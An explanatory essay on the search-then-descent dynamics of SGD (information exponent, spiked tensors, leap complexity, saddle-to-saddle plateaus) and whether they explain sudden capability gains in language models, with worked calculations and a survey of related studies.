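# Does the search-then-descent behaviour of SGD explain sudden capability gains in large models?

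## What is being asked, and what must one know first?

Developers train almost all neural networks, including the large language models behind current AI systems, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from random settings and improves them in a very long series of small steps, each using only a few examples. For some learning problems, mathematicians can work out the rate of improvement, which is very uneven. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied problems in which SGD must find one unknown direction in a space of many dimensions. They proved that, in all but the simplest of these problems, SGD uses nearly all the data in a "search" phase with little visible progress, then finds the direction in a short "descent" phase.

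Large language models sometimes gain abilities in a way that looks similar to SGD's search-then-descent behaviour. Small and somewhat larger models fail at a task such as three-digit addition, and then a still larger one succeeds. Is SGD's long search the reason?

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, propose a connection between SGD's search-then-descent behaviour and sudden capability gains. They treat training as the learning of many separate "skills", each with its own plateau and sharp drop in error, and cite the sudden abilities of language models as an observed counterpart. Their proofs cover networks with two layers and purely random inputs. A language model has dozens of layers and trains on human text, so the proofs alone don't establish whether the same explanation applies to it.

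### Loss, gradient steps and scaling laws

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion of them. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes it as a common measure for comparing models from different developers.

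The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new w = w − η · ∇L(w; x)

Here w denotes the parameters, x the example, L the loss and η the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so SGD uses one randomly drawn example, or a small batch, instead. Each step is therefore noisy and matches the full-dataset step only on average.

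SGD is meant to lower the population loss, which is the average loss over every example that the data source could produce. Nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners estimate it on examples that they kept out of training. In one-pass training, which the mathematical literature calls online SGD, the algorithm uses each example once and then discards it. Each new example is therefore also a fair test, because it played no part in the earlier steps. A network that passes thousands of times over a small fixed dataset can overfit, meaning that it fits those examples almost perfectly but still fails on new ones.

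Developers also compare finished models with one another. When they train a series of models with more and more computation, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the loss falls along a smooth curve close to a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

A scaling law relates a model's loss L to compute C by L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where L₀ is a floor and a and b are positive constants. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, anywhere on the curve, and no model size stands out. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves for cross-entropy loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. Any account of sudden abilities has to be compatible with that smoothness.

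### Two random directions are almost perpendicular

The simplest target in the theory is a single-index model, in which the correct answer depends on the input only through its projection on one unknown direction, which is a weighted sum of the input's d numbers. The correlation m between the learned direction and the true one measures the learner's progress. With both directions scaled to length 1, m is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and the learner has learned nothing about the true direction, and 1 when the learner has found it.

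A random start puts m very close to 0. If we rotate the coordinates so that the true direction is the first axis, m is the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average, and a typical m is about 1/√d, with either sign. That is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees. Repeated guessing does not help, because at d = 10,000 the chance that a random direction has a correlation larger than 0.1, in either sign, is about 1 in 10²³.

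Ben Arous and colleagues define their two phases by the value of m. In the search phase, m grows from about 1/√d to some positive value, such as 0.5, that does not shrink as d grows. In the descent phase, m moves from there towards 1. In their setting the population loss depends only on m, and its graph can be nearly flat around m = 0, so a gradient step there contains far more noise than signal. A whole number k, the information exponent, determines both how flat the graph is there and how the length of the search scales as a power of d.

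A network can make progress while its loss stays flat. For example, a correlation may grow fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, without visibly changing the loss. The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes this in networks that learn parities, meaning whether the number of ones among a few particular bits is odd or even. The error and the loss drop abruptly, while the weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually.

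### What people mean by a sudden gain

The usual definition of an emergent ability, from Wei and colleagues, is an ability that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted performance against training compute, using a separate finished model for each point. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2·10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). For LaMDA, a family of language models from Google, the rise came at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). The threshold is therefore not fixed by the task, and better training data may lower it. Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why these abilities emerge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses their definition, and also reports the objection that some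 jumps come from the choice of performance measure.

The definition compares finished models, whereas an SGD plateau occurs while a single model is training. People call both "sudden", along with a third kind of event that is in the news more often, so it helps to check what the horizontal axis measures.

A **within-run jump** is a sudden gain during the training of one model, plotted against training steps or samples. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced such jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from many points in training). In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it assigned to the right token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Ten models of the same size with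 different random starting weights jumped at different times, and some smaller models never did.

An **across-size jump** is a sudden gain from one fully trained model to the next as size or compute increases. GPT-3's arithmetic curve is an example.

A **release jump** is a sudden gain between successive released systems, plotted by release date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a very clear example. The two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

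Released systems differ in many ways besides size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss, the loss from the first stage of training on text, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this later stage. Two systems with the same pretraining loss can therefore have very different abilities.

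Plotting loss against date can also create a bend that would not appear if loss were plotted against compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of OpenAI's models against release date. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A developer who began to increase compute more quickly would produce such a bend even if loss were a smooth function of compute. Without figures for compute, the plot cannot show whether the way the models learn has changed.

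Each kind of jump can occur without the others. Imagine a developer who trains models of several sizes for 100,000 steps each, puts two systems on sale one after the other, and tests three abilities:

| Ability | During training | Finished models | Two successive releases | Only jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% until step 40,000, then 100%, at every size | 100% at every size | 100%, then 100% | Within-run |
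| Translation | Steady climb to the final score | 2% up to 1 billion parameters, 95% above | 95%, then 95%, because only large models go on sale | Across-size |
| Arithmetic | Steady climb to the final score | 20% at every size | 20%, then 99%, because the second system includes a calculator | Release |

A jump within a training run can still produce a jump across model sizes if its timing depends on size. Suppose small models learn to copy at step 160,000 and large ones at step 40,000. If training stops at step 100,000, only the large models can copy, so a plot of ability against model size also shows a jump. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier on average and more reliably, and at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten runs solved the repetition task. A theory about single training runs could therefore be relevant to the abilities that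 Wei and colleagues catalogued.

### Grokking is a different delay

Grokking also involves a long wait followed by sudden success, and it is easy to mistake for a search plateau. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. The network trained on half of all possible equations and reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took about a million steps to become nearly perfect.

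The training loss is enough to distinguish grokking from a search phase. In grokking, it falls long before test accuracy rises, whereas in a search phase it stays high because the network has not yet found anything that helps with any example. One-pass training also rules out grokking in the strict sense, since no example repeats and the network has no fixed set to memorise first. Even with a fixed set, Power and colleagues saw the training and validation curves stay closer together when the dataset was larger.

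*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed domains such as modular arithmetic, although general-purpose language models have shown similar behaviour. The survey adds that standard grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, number of passes over the data and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), and that nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over. A grokking curve is therefore poor evidence for or against search and descent in a language model.

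### What an explanation would have to deliver

A plateau followed by a sharp drop can have several causes, including a change in the data halfway through training or a pass-or-fail score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. The same caution applies to a formula that fits a plateau.

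The explanation first requires that some part of the network be almost uncorrelated with a feature the ability needs during the plateau, and that the correlation grow before the loss drops. Researchers would have to identify the feature and measure it. Baherwani and colleagues have a candidate, attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In the repetition task, these patterns were roughly uniform before the jump. Afterwards, some singled out the previous token and others the token to copy. Researchers still have to show that this change is the same process as an escape from m ≈ 1/√d.

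Timing is a harder test, because the theory makes numerical predictions. If the number of samples n has to grow as d², doubling the input dimension d requires four times the data; if n has to grow as d³, it requires eight times. In the model of Ren and colleagues, with k = 4 and all else equal, a neuron that starts with twice the correlation leaves its plateau in a quarter of the time. Runs that differ only in their starting weights should therefore jump at different times, and the differences should be predictable from those weights. The scatter among the Pythia runs loosely fits this, but scatter alone would fit many other explanations. It is also unclear what d corresponds to in a language model, since context length, network width and vocabulary size are all candidates.

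The account must also predict the effects of interventions. If the search for a missing feature causes the delay, supplying the feature should end it, while a change that leaves the search as hard as before should have little effect. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that had an ability and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, in up to 16 attention heads (the units that compute these patterns). This immediately produced most of the missing performance.

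In an earlier experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues changed the network's architecture before training so that the induction circuit could form within one layer. This circuit continues a repeated sequence by looking back to what followed last time, and it normally needs two layers. With the change, one-layer models became able to learn from their context, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. Both experiments are good evidence that the timing of a within-run jump can depend on one specific component, but they don't show whether the delay grows as a power of d. They also provide little evidence about release jumps, for which outside researchers seldom have access to the training runs they would need to repeat such tests.

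## Why does SGD search for so long and then learn quickly?

The prediction that a plateau lengthens as a power of the dimension d comes from a simple problem. The learner tries to find one unknown direction v and keeps a single guess w. Ben Arous and colleagues give both vectors length 1, so w is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.

To stay on the sphere, the learner rescales w to length 1 after every gradient step:

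new w = (w − η · ∇L) / ‖w − η · ∇L‖

Here ∇L is only the part of the gradient tangent to the sphere. Since this is online SGD, the number of steps equals the number of samples n.

The population loss in these problems depends on w only through m, the correlation between w and v. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, so their d coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Rotation doesn't change this distribution, so rotating w and v together doesn't change the population loss, and the loss can depend only on the angle between them. It can therefore be written as a function φ(m) on the interval from −1 to 1.

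### The information exponent

The information exponent k is the order of the first non-zero term when φ is expanded in powers of m around 0:

φ(m) = φ(0) − a · m^k + higher powers of m, with a > 0

With k = 1, the curve slopes downwards at m = 0. With k = 2, it is level at m = 0 and falls away on both sides. With k = 3, it is also level there but falls on only one side. The larger k is, the flatter the curve is around this starting point.

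In a single-index model, the label is y = f(v·x) plus some noise. The function f is called the link function. The learner knows f but not v, predicts f(w·x), and pays the squared error. To find k, one writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Any two of them are uncorrelated when z is a standard normal variable. Let h_j be the j-th polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, and let u_j be its coefficient in f. Since w·x and v·x are two standard normal variables with correlation m, the average of h_i(w·x) · h_j(v·x) is m^j if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the squared error then gives

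φ(m) = 2 · Σ u_j² · (1 − m^j) + constant

The power m^j appears only if u_j is not zero, so k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which u_j is not zero. Equivalently, k is the lowest degree of any non-constant polynomial of z that correlates with f(z).

For the ReLU link function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the average of z · f(z) is 1/2, so k = 1. For f(z) = z², that average is 0 because positive and negative z cancel, but the average of (z² − 1) · f(z) is 3 − 1 = 2, so k = 2. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of z · f(z) is 3 − 3 = 0, the average of (z² − 1) · f(z) is also 0 by symmetry, and k = 3. The plain cube z³ has k = 1, since the average of z · z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z removes the linear trend that would have helped the learner early on.

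Learning with z² is known as phase retrieval, because it means recovering a signal from measurements whose signs are missing. Ben Arous and colleagues work out k for several other standard problems. Logistic regression has k = 1, and finding the main axis of variation in a stream of data has k = 2. For two clusters of points centred at v and −v, k depends on their sizes. If one cluster is larger, k = 1, because the average of all the points is shifted towards that cluster's centre. If they are equally large, the average is zero and k = 2.

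### Spiked tensors

The spiked tensor model is a different problem with the same kind of loss. A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices, so it is a list for p = 1, a matrix for p = 2 and a cube of numbers for p = 3. For p = 3, the signal is a tensor built from the unknown direction v, with v_i · v_j · v_l as its entry at position (i, j, l). The learner receives copies of this tensor with fresh random noise of mean 0 and variance 1 added to each entry. At d = 100, a typical entry of the signal is about 0.001, which is far smaller than the noise.

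The learner looks for the w whose own tensor best matches the copies, so the loss is minus the sum of Y_ijl · w_i · w_j · w_l over all positions, where Y is the noisy copy. The noise averages out, and the signal part factorises:

Σ v_i v_j v_l · w_i w_j w_l = (v·w)³ = m³

The population loss is therefore −m³. For a general order p it is −m^p, so k = p. This result holds even if the noise isn't Gaussian, as long as its entries are independent, have the same distribution, and have a finite sixth moment, which excludes only distributions with very heavy tails.

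### How a flat loss becomes a long wait

Near m = 0 the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1), and a gradient step is proportional to the slope. If the learner could follow the population loss exactly, one step would change the correlation by

change in m ≈ η · c · m^(k−1)

for some constant c. When k = 1, the right-hand side does not depend on m, so m grows at a steady pace and there is no plateau. When k = 2, m grows in proportion to itself, like compound interest, and the time from 1/√d to a fixed value such as 0.5 is proportional to log d. From k = 3 on, growth is slower than that while m is small and faster later. Most of the time then goes on the first few doublings.

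The case k = 3 is easy to solve. Leaving out noise and the curvature of the sphere, the equation is dm/dt = m² in suitable units of time, and its solution is

t = 1/m(0) − 1/m(t)

The following table shows how training proceeds from m = 0.01, a typical starting value for d = 10,000. The last column uses a loss proportional to 1 − m³, which is exact for the link function z³ − 3z.

| m | Time so far | Share of total time | Fall in loss so far |
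|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% | none |
| 0.02 | 50 | 51% | 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 80 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 99% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 99 | 100% | 100% |

m takes half the run to reach 0.02 and about 90% of it to reach 0.1, when the loss has fallen by only 0.1%. Someone who watched only the loss would see almost no change for nine tenths of the run, then seven eighths of the total improvement in the last hundredth. Yet m grows continuously and by the same rule throughout. The curvature of the sphere slows m as it approaches 1, so the real end is a little less abrupt than the table suggests.

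The share of time spent reaching 0.1 depends on k. From the same start, it is half when k = 2 and 99% when k = 4.

The k = 2 pattern appears in two recent studies of small networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) reports experiments with random starts in which the escape time grew roughly linearly with log d, while the time from the escape to the best solution hardly changed with d. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies networks whose neurons square their input. On the plateau, the correlation between each of the network's p neurons and each of the target's p* neurons grows exponentially at the rate 8/(p · p*). These correlations start at order 1/√d, so the wait is again proportional to log d.

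### Why noise makes the search longer

An actual SGD step uses the gradient of one example, which differs from the population gradient in every coordinate. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) compares the size of this one-example gradient with its useful part, the average component along v. Each coordinate of the gradient is a random number of order 1, so its squared length is about d, while the useful part is only about m^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 10,000, the useful part at the start is about 0.0001, and the whole gradient has length about 100.

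Almost all of each step is therefore sideways motion, in directions that have nothing to do with v. A sideways step of length η√d makes w slightly longer. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks all its components, including m, by a fraction of about η²d/2. On average, and up to constants,

change in m ≈ η · m^(k−1) − ½ · η² · d · m

The gain is proportional to η and the shrinkage to η², so a small enough step increases m on average, while too large a step decreases it. The two terms balance at η = 2m^(k−2)/d. At a random start, m ≈ 1/√d, so the largest useful step is of order d^(−k/2), or about one millionth for k = 3 and d = 10,000.

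Ben Arous and colleagues arrive at the same limit on η by a different argument. The gradient also has a random error along v itself. These errors average to zero, but their sum grows like a random walk and reaches about η√n after n samples. Once the sum exceeds the initial correlation of 1/√d, it can cancel that correlation, on which all later growth depends. With n = d^(k−1), keeping the sum below 1/√d requires η of order d^(−k/2).

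The length of the search follows for k ≥ 3. Without noise, it takes about d^((k−2)/2) / η steps. Putting in the largest useful step gives

d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1)

For k = 3 this is √d · d^(3/2) = d². One factor of d is the squared length of the gradient noise. The remaining d^(k−2) comes from the weak signal at the start, which both slows the growth of m and lowers the largest step size at which m can grow.

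A learner could take larger steps as m increases, since the balance point η = 2m^(k−2)/d rises with m. Damian and colleagues calculate that under the best such schedule, m grows by about m^(2k−3)/d per step. The total number of samples is still of order d^(k−1), but an even larger share of them is used near the start. For k = 3 and a start at 0.01, three quarters of the samples are used to reach 0.02 and 99% to reach 0.1.

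### What the theorems state

The calculation above is a sketch that treats averages as if they were the path of a single run. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the outcome is right for actual runs, with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows. Their result has two sides, one for too few samples and one for enough:

| k | SGD fails if n is far below | SGD succeeds if n is far above | Lower bound at d = 3,000, constants left out |
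|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | d log d | d (log d)² | 24,000 |
| 3 | d² | d² (log d)² | 9 million |
| 4 | d³ | d³ (log d)² | 27 billion |

For every k ≥ 3, the sample threshold is d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. With too few samples, the largest correlation m reached during the run tends to 0 as d grows, so the learner doesn't find even part of the answer. When the learner succeeds, m tends to 1.

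A separate theorem covers the descent. Once m has reached any fixed positive value, SGD stays close to the path of noise-free descent on the population loss, and Ben Arous and colleagues estimate that the rest of the descent takes order d samples, whatever k is. That figure requires a step size of order 1/d. Damian and colleagues' procedure changes the step size when the search ends. A learner that kept the tiny step from the search would need about d^(k/2) samples for the descent. For k ≥ 3 this is still a vanishing share of d^(k−1), so with either step size, nearly all the data goes into the search when d is large. For k = 2 the descent's share shrinks only as 1/log d, and log d is still only 8 at d = 3,000.

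Ben Arous and colleagues call these thresholds sharp because the lower and upper bounds have the same power of d. No proof could therefore show that this algorithm learns a k = 3 target from, say, d^1.5 samples. The constant factors and some of the logarithmic factors remain unknown, so the theorems predict how the wait grows with d but cannot be used to tell whether it is one million samples or twenty million at a particular d.

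They also do not determine when an individual run will escape. In the noise-free equation for k = 3, the waiting time is proportional to 1/m(0), and m(0) varies widely between random starts. Its magnitude is below 0.13/√d in one start out of ten and above 1.64/√d in another one out of ten, which gives a thirteenfold range in waiting time even without noise.

The theorems also assume that m > 0 at the start, which holds for half of all random starts. For even k this assumption is harmless, because the loss is symmetric near m = 0 and a learner with m < 0 moves towards −v instead. With the link function z², v and −v give identical labels. For k = 1, the loss slopes downwards at m = 0, so the average drift carries a learner with m slightly below 0 across to the positive side. For odd k from 3 on, a learner that starts with m < 0 drifts up towards m = 0, where the slope vanishes, and the theorems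 do not cover what happens next.

### Simulations at d = 3,000

Ben Arous and colleagues also ran the algorithm at d = 3,000, where a typical random start has m ≈ 0.018. They ran it four times from random starts for each of two link functions. They allowed 100 samples per dimension for z² (300,000 in all) and 30,000 per dimension for z³ − 3z (90 million, or about ten times d²). In both cases m stayed small for most of the run and then rose steeply. The four runs followed visibly different paths through the search.

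They then repeated the experiment from a warm start of m = 0.5, with 500 samples per dimension, or 1.5 million in total. SGD now converged quickly with both link functions, and the runs nearly coincided with one another and with the noise-free curve. The runs for z³ − 3z used one sixtieth of the data allowed for the random starts. The warm start separates the difficulty of the target from that of the starting point. Once m is 0.5, the target with k = 3 is hardly more difficult than the one with k = 2.

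Another comparison used the same inputs with three link functions, z³, z² and z³ − 3z, whose information exponents are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The time to convergence differed greatly among them, even though the formulas z³ and z³ − 3z look similar.

These simulations illustrate the two phases well, but they provide little evidence about the exponent because they all use the same d. Testing whether the wait grows as d² would require several values of d, so the evidence for the power law comes from the proof.

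When runs escape the plateau at different times, their average rises more gradually than any one of them, so an averaged curve can hide a jump that occurs in every run. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) plots the correlation for a related problem with d = 20, both for a single run and as an average over 100 runs.

### How a random start changes the path

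Researchers often study SGD in high dimensions by letting d grow, taking a step size proportional to 1/d, and deriving a differential equation for a few summary quantities such as m. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) proved that such equations describe SGD correctly for a broad class of problems, including spiked matrices and tensors. In some of the paper's examples, a random start leads to a sub-optimal solution with a probability that does not shrink to zero as d grows.

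The differential equation alone is misleading about the search phase, because for k ≥ 2 it predicts that a learner with a random start stays at m = 0 forever. A random start has m ≈ 1/√d, which becomes 0 in the limit, and the slope at m = 0 is zero. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, instead studies √d · m, which is of order 1 at the start. This quantity follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a push proportional to its distance from zero. The push is towards or away from zero, depending largely on k.

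For k ≥ 3, the push points inwards. Once the length of w has settled, the correlation fluctuates around zero at a size of about 1/√d, and a number of samples proportional to d is too few for it to escape. This agrees with the balance of gain and shrinkage above, in which a step of order 1/d is too large for the search by a factor of about d^((k−2)/2). For k = 2, the direction depends on the link function, the step size and the label noise. Rangriz calculates that in phase retrieval the push points outwards for every step size that keeps the learner stable, provided the label noise has variance at most 4. The correlation then grows exponentially from its small initial value, which is why about d log d samples are enough. With more label noise, the push turns inwards for a narrow range of large step sizes.

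In Rangriz's version, the length of w can also change, so SGD can fail in a way that is impossible on the sphere. In phase retrieval without label noise, w grows without bound if the step size is above about 0.09/d.

The input distribution also matters more during the search than during the descent. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) replaces Gaussian inputs with inputs whose coordinates are independent and have the same mean and variance, but otherwise follow almost any distribution. As long as the starting point and the true direction are spread over many coordinates, the differential equation stays the same, but the random motion around m = 0 can change. The paper's counterexample uses skewed inputs and the link function (z³ − 3z) + (z² − 1), for which k = 2. The skew adds a drift of order 1/√d, which is negligible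 during the descent but comparable to m during the search, when m is also of order 1/√d. A smooth theory that fits the visible drop in the loss can therefore be wrong about the plateau before it.

### What the proof assumes

The theorems assume one unknown direction of known length, a population loss that falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1, fresh samples, a known link function and small steps. The formula that computes k from Hermite coefficients also requires isotropic Gaussian inputs. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

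The assumption of Gaussian inputs matters mainly for single-index models. The general theorem requires only that the population loss depend on m alone and that the one-example gradients not have extreme outliers. Spiked tensors with non-Gaussian noise meet these conditions, as does linear regression with non-Gaussian inputs. The assumption of isotropy is harder to drop. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (2025) analyses phase retrieval under noise-free gradient descent when the variance of the inputs falls off as a power law from one direction to the next. The learner still escapes, but its descent afterwards is slower than in the isotropic case because progress is slow in the many directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

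Each step uses a fresh example that is independent of the current w, so its error is zero on average and the accumulated errors grow only like a random walk. If the learner's state influences the inputs, k can lose its meaning. Rajaraman and Han let the learner choose each input as a mixture of its current guess and a random direction, with every input of length 1. For the link function z³, their bound on the number of steps grows as d³ for a long "burn-in" period and as d² for the phase after it. With Gaussian inputs, the same function has k = 1 and no plateau. The information exponent therefore depends on both the link function and the distribution of inputs.

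The assumption of a known link function conceals several ways to get stuck. Suppose the labels come from f but the learner fits a different function g. The loss then contains the products of their coefficients, u_j(f) · u_j(g), in place of the squares, and a product can be zero or negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give examples:

- The labels follow z² − 1 and the learner fits a straight line. The two functions share no coefficient, so the population loss is completely flat and the learner wanders over the sphere without ever finding v.
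- The m² term helps and the m⁴ term hurts, in equal measure. The learner escapes on the usual k = 2 schedule, but then stops at m ≈ 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, because the loss has its minimum there.
- The leading coefficient has the wrong sign. The starting region is now a valley, and SGD does not leave it in any number of steps that is polynomial in d.

The flat loss curve in the first example looks just like the start of a long search, so a plateau alone does not show that the loss will drop.

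The steps are small partly because the proof requires it and partly because of the noise. For k ≥ 3, the lower bound of d^(k−1) samples applies to step sizes no larger than about 1/√(dn). For step sizes up to order 1/d, the same argument rules out success only below about d^(k/2) samples, or d^(3/2) for k = 3. The algorithm also matters, since Damian and colleagues' main result is that SGD on a smoothed version of the loss needs only about d^(k/2) samples.

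The theorems also cover only a single layer. Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, studied a network with two layers, each with one unknown direction and a link function with k = 1. A single layer of this kind has no plateau, but with two, each layer's correlation initially grows at a rate proportional to the other's, so both start slowly and then grow exponentially together. Dai and Bruna proved that the search takes at most about d (log d)² samples and that reaching an error of ε takes about d · log(1/ε) more. The earlier proof did not carry over directly because the second layer's inputs, which are the first layer's outputs, are not Gaussian. In their simulations with k > 1, online SGD did not learn the target at all.

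## What changes when several features must be found?

Ben Arous and colleagues proved their theorems for a learner with one direction to find, so its loss has one plateau and one drop. In a multi-index model, the target depends on the input only through its projections onto several unknown directions, whose number stays fixed as d grows. The learner can find some directions before others, and those it has found may make the rest easier to find.

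Binary inputs give the simplest examples. Each of the d coordinates is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the target depends on only a few of them. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of distinct coordinates. Different products are uncorrelated, so they serve the same purpose as Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian inputs.

### The leap

Two targets can depend on the same three coordinates and still differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. An example is the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and its last term alone, the parity x₁x₂x₃, which is −1 if an odd number of the three coordinates are −1.

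Suppose a neuron starts with random weights of about 1/√d. When the target is the parity, the gradient on the x₁ weight is proportional to the product of the weights on x₂ and x₃, which is about 1/d at the start. The same holds for the other two weights, so all three grow slowly together, as m does when k = 3. In general, for a product of k coordinates, the initial gradient on each of their weights is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which is the slope m^(k−1) from the single-direction problem at m ≈ 1/√d.

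With the staircase, the term x₁ pushes the weight on x₁ at full strength from the first step. Once that weight is large, the term x₁x₂ pushes strongly on the weight on x₂. Once both weights are large, the term x₁x₂x₃ does the same for the weight on x₃.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this difference in *SGD learning on neural networks* with a number they call the leap. When the target's terms are put in some order, each term adds a number of coordinates that no earlier term contains. The largest of these numbers is the size of the hardest step in that order, and the leap is the smallest size the hardest step can have across all orders. The staircase has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3.

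For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The target z³ − 3z therefore has leap 3, although it involves only one coordinate. When a target depends on a single coordinate, the leap equals the information exponent k. With several coordinates, the two can differ because k describes only the start of training. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ has k = 1, but after finding x₁ the learner still has to find four coordinates at once, so the leap is 4.

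Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient for online SGD on a fully connected network. The number of samples n is the same. The running time is longer because each step computes a gradient with d components for each neuron, so training a network of fixed size takes about d^max(leap, 2) operations in total. The table applies the conjecture to three targets that depend on the same six coordinates.

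| Target | Leap | Samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | d⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | d² |

Adding terms makes the target easier to learn. At d = 100, ignoring constants, the number of samples SGD needs falls from ten billion to ten thousand to one hundred. A kernel method, which fixes its features in advance and learns only their weights, gains nothing from the extra terms. Abbe and colleagues show that it needs at least about d⁶ samples for each of the three targets.

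The conjecture has to exclude a negligible set of coefficients because the same three researchers had already found special leap-1 targets on binary inputs that two-layer networks do not learn in order d steps.

### One plateau after another

A target with several leaps produces several plateaus. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downwards. The network slowly finds the coordinates of the next term, fits that term quickly, and arrives near another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

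Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 300 neurons at d = 100. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 coordinates. After learning x₁, the network therefore had to make leaps of 4, 4 and 5. Since the four terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the squared error should start at 4 and fall by 1 each time the network learns a term. The network learned the terms in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts.

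They saw similar curves in five-layer networks. For a leap-3 target, the plateaus became clearer as they raised d from 50 to 400. In another test at d = 500, a five-layer network got stuck on a plateau when the target was z³ − 3z, but not when they added the term z to the target, which lowers the leap to 1.

A network may still have trouble fitting a function after it has found the relevant coordinates. When trained on Gaussian inputs to learn the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a two-layer network quickly found all three coordinates but then struggled to fit the terms. A deeper network fitted them faster, and Abbe and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

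The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with smooth neurons and Gaussian inputs, and to targets in which each term contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. The relevant directions must be coordinate axes. Training is also modified so that SGD trains only the first layer, with limits on the size of its weights, and then only the second. When the terms of such a target are plain products of coordinates, about d^(leap − 1) steps are enough. With a constant step size, the theorem gives the right total time but overestimates the time for the smaller leaps. Correcting this requires a changing step size and leaps that grow during training, so the theory does not establish the full sequence of plateaus when a large leap comes before a small one.

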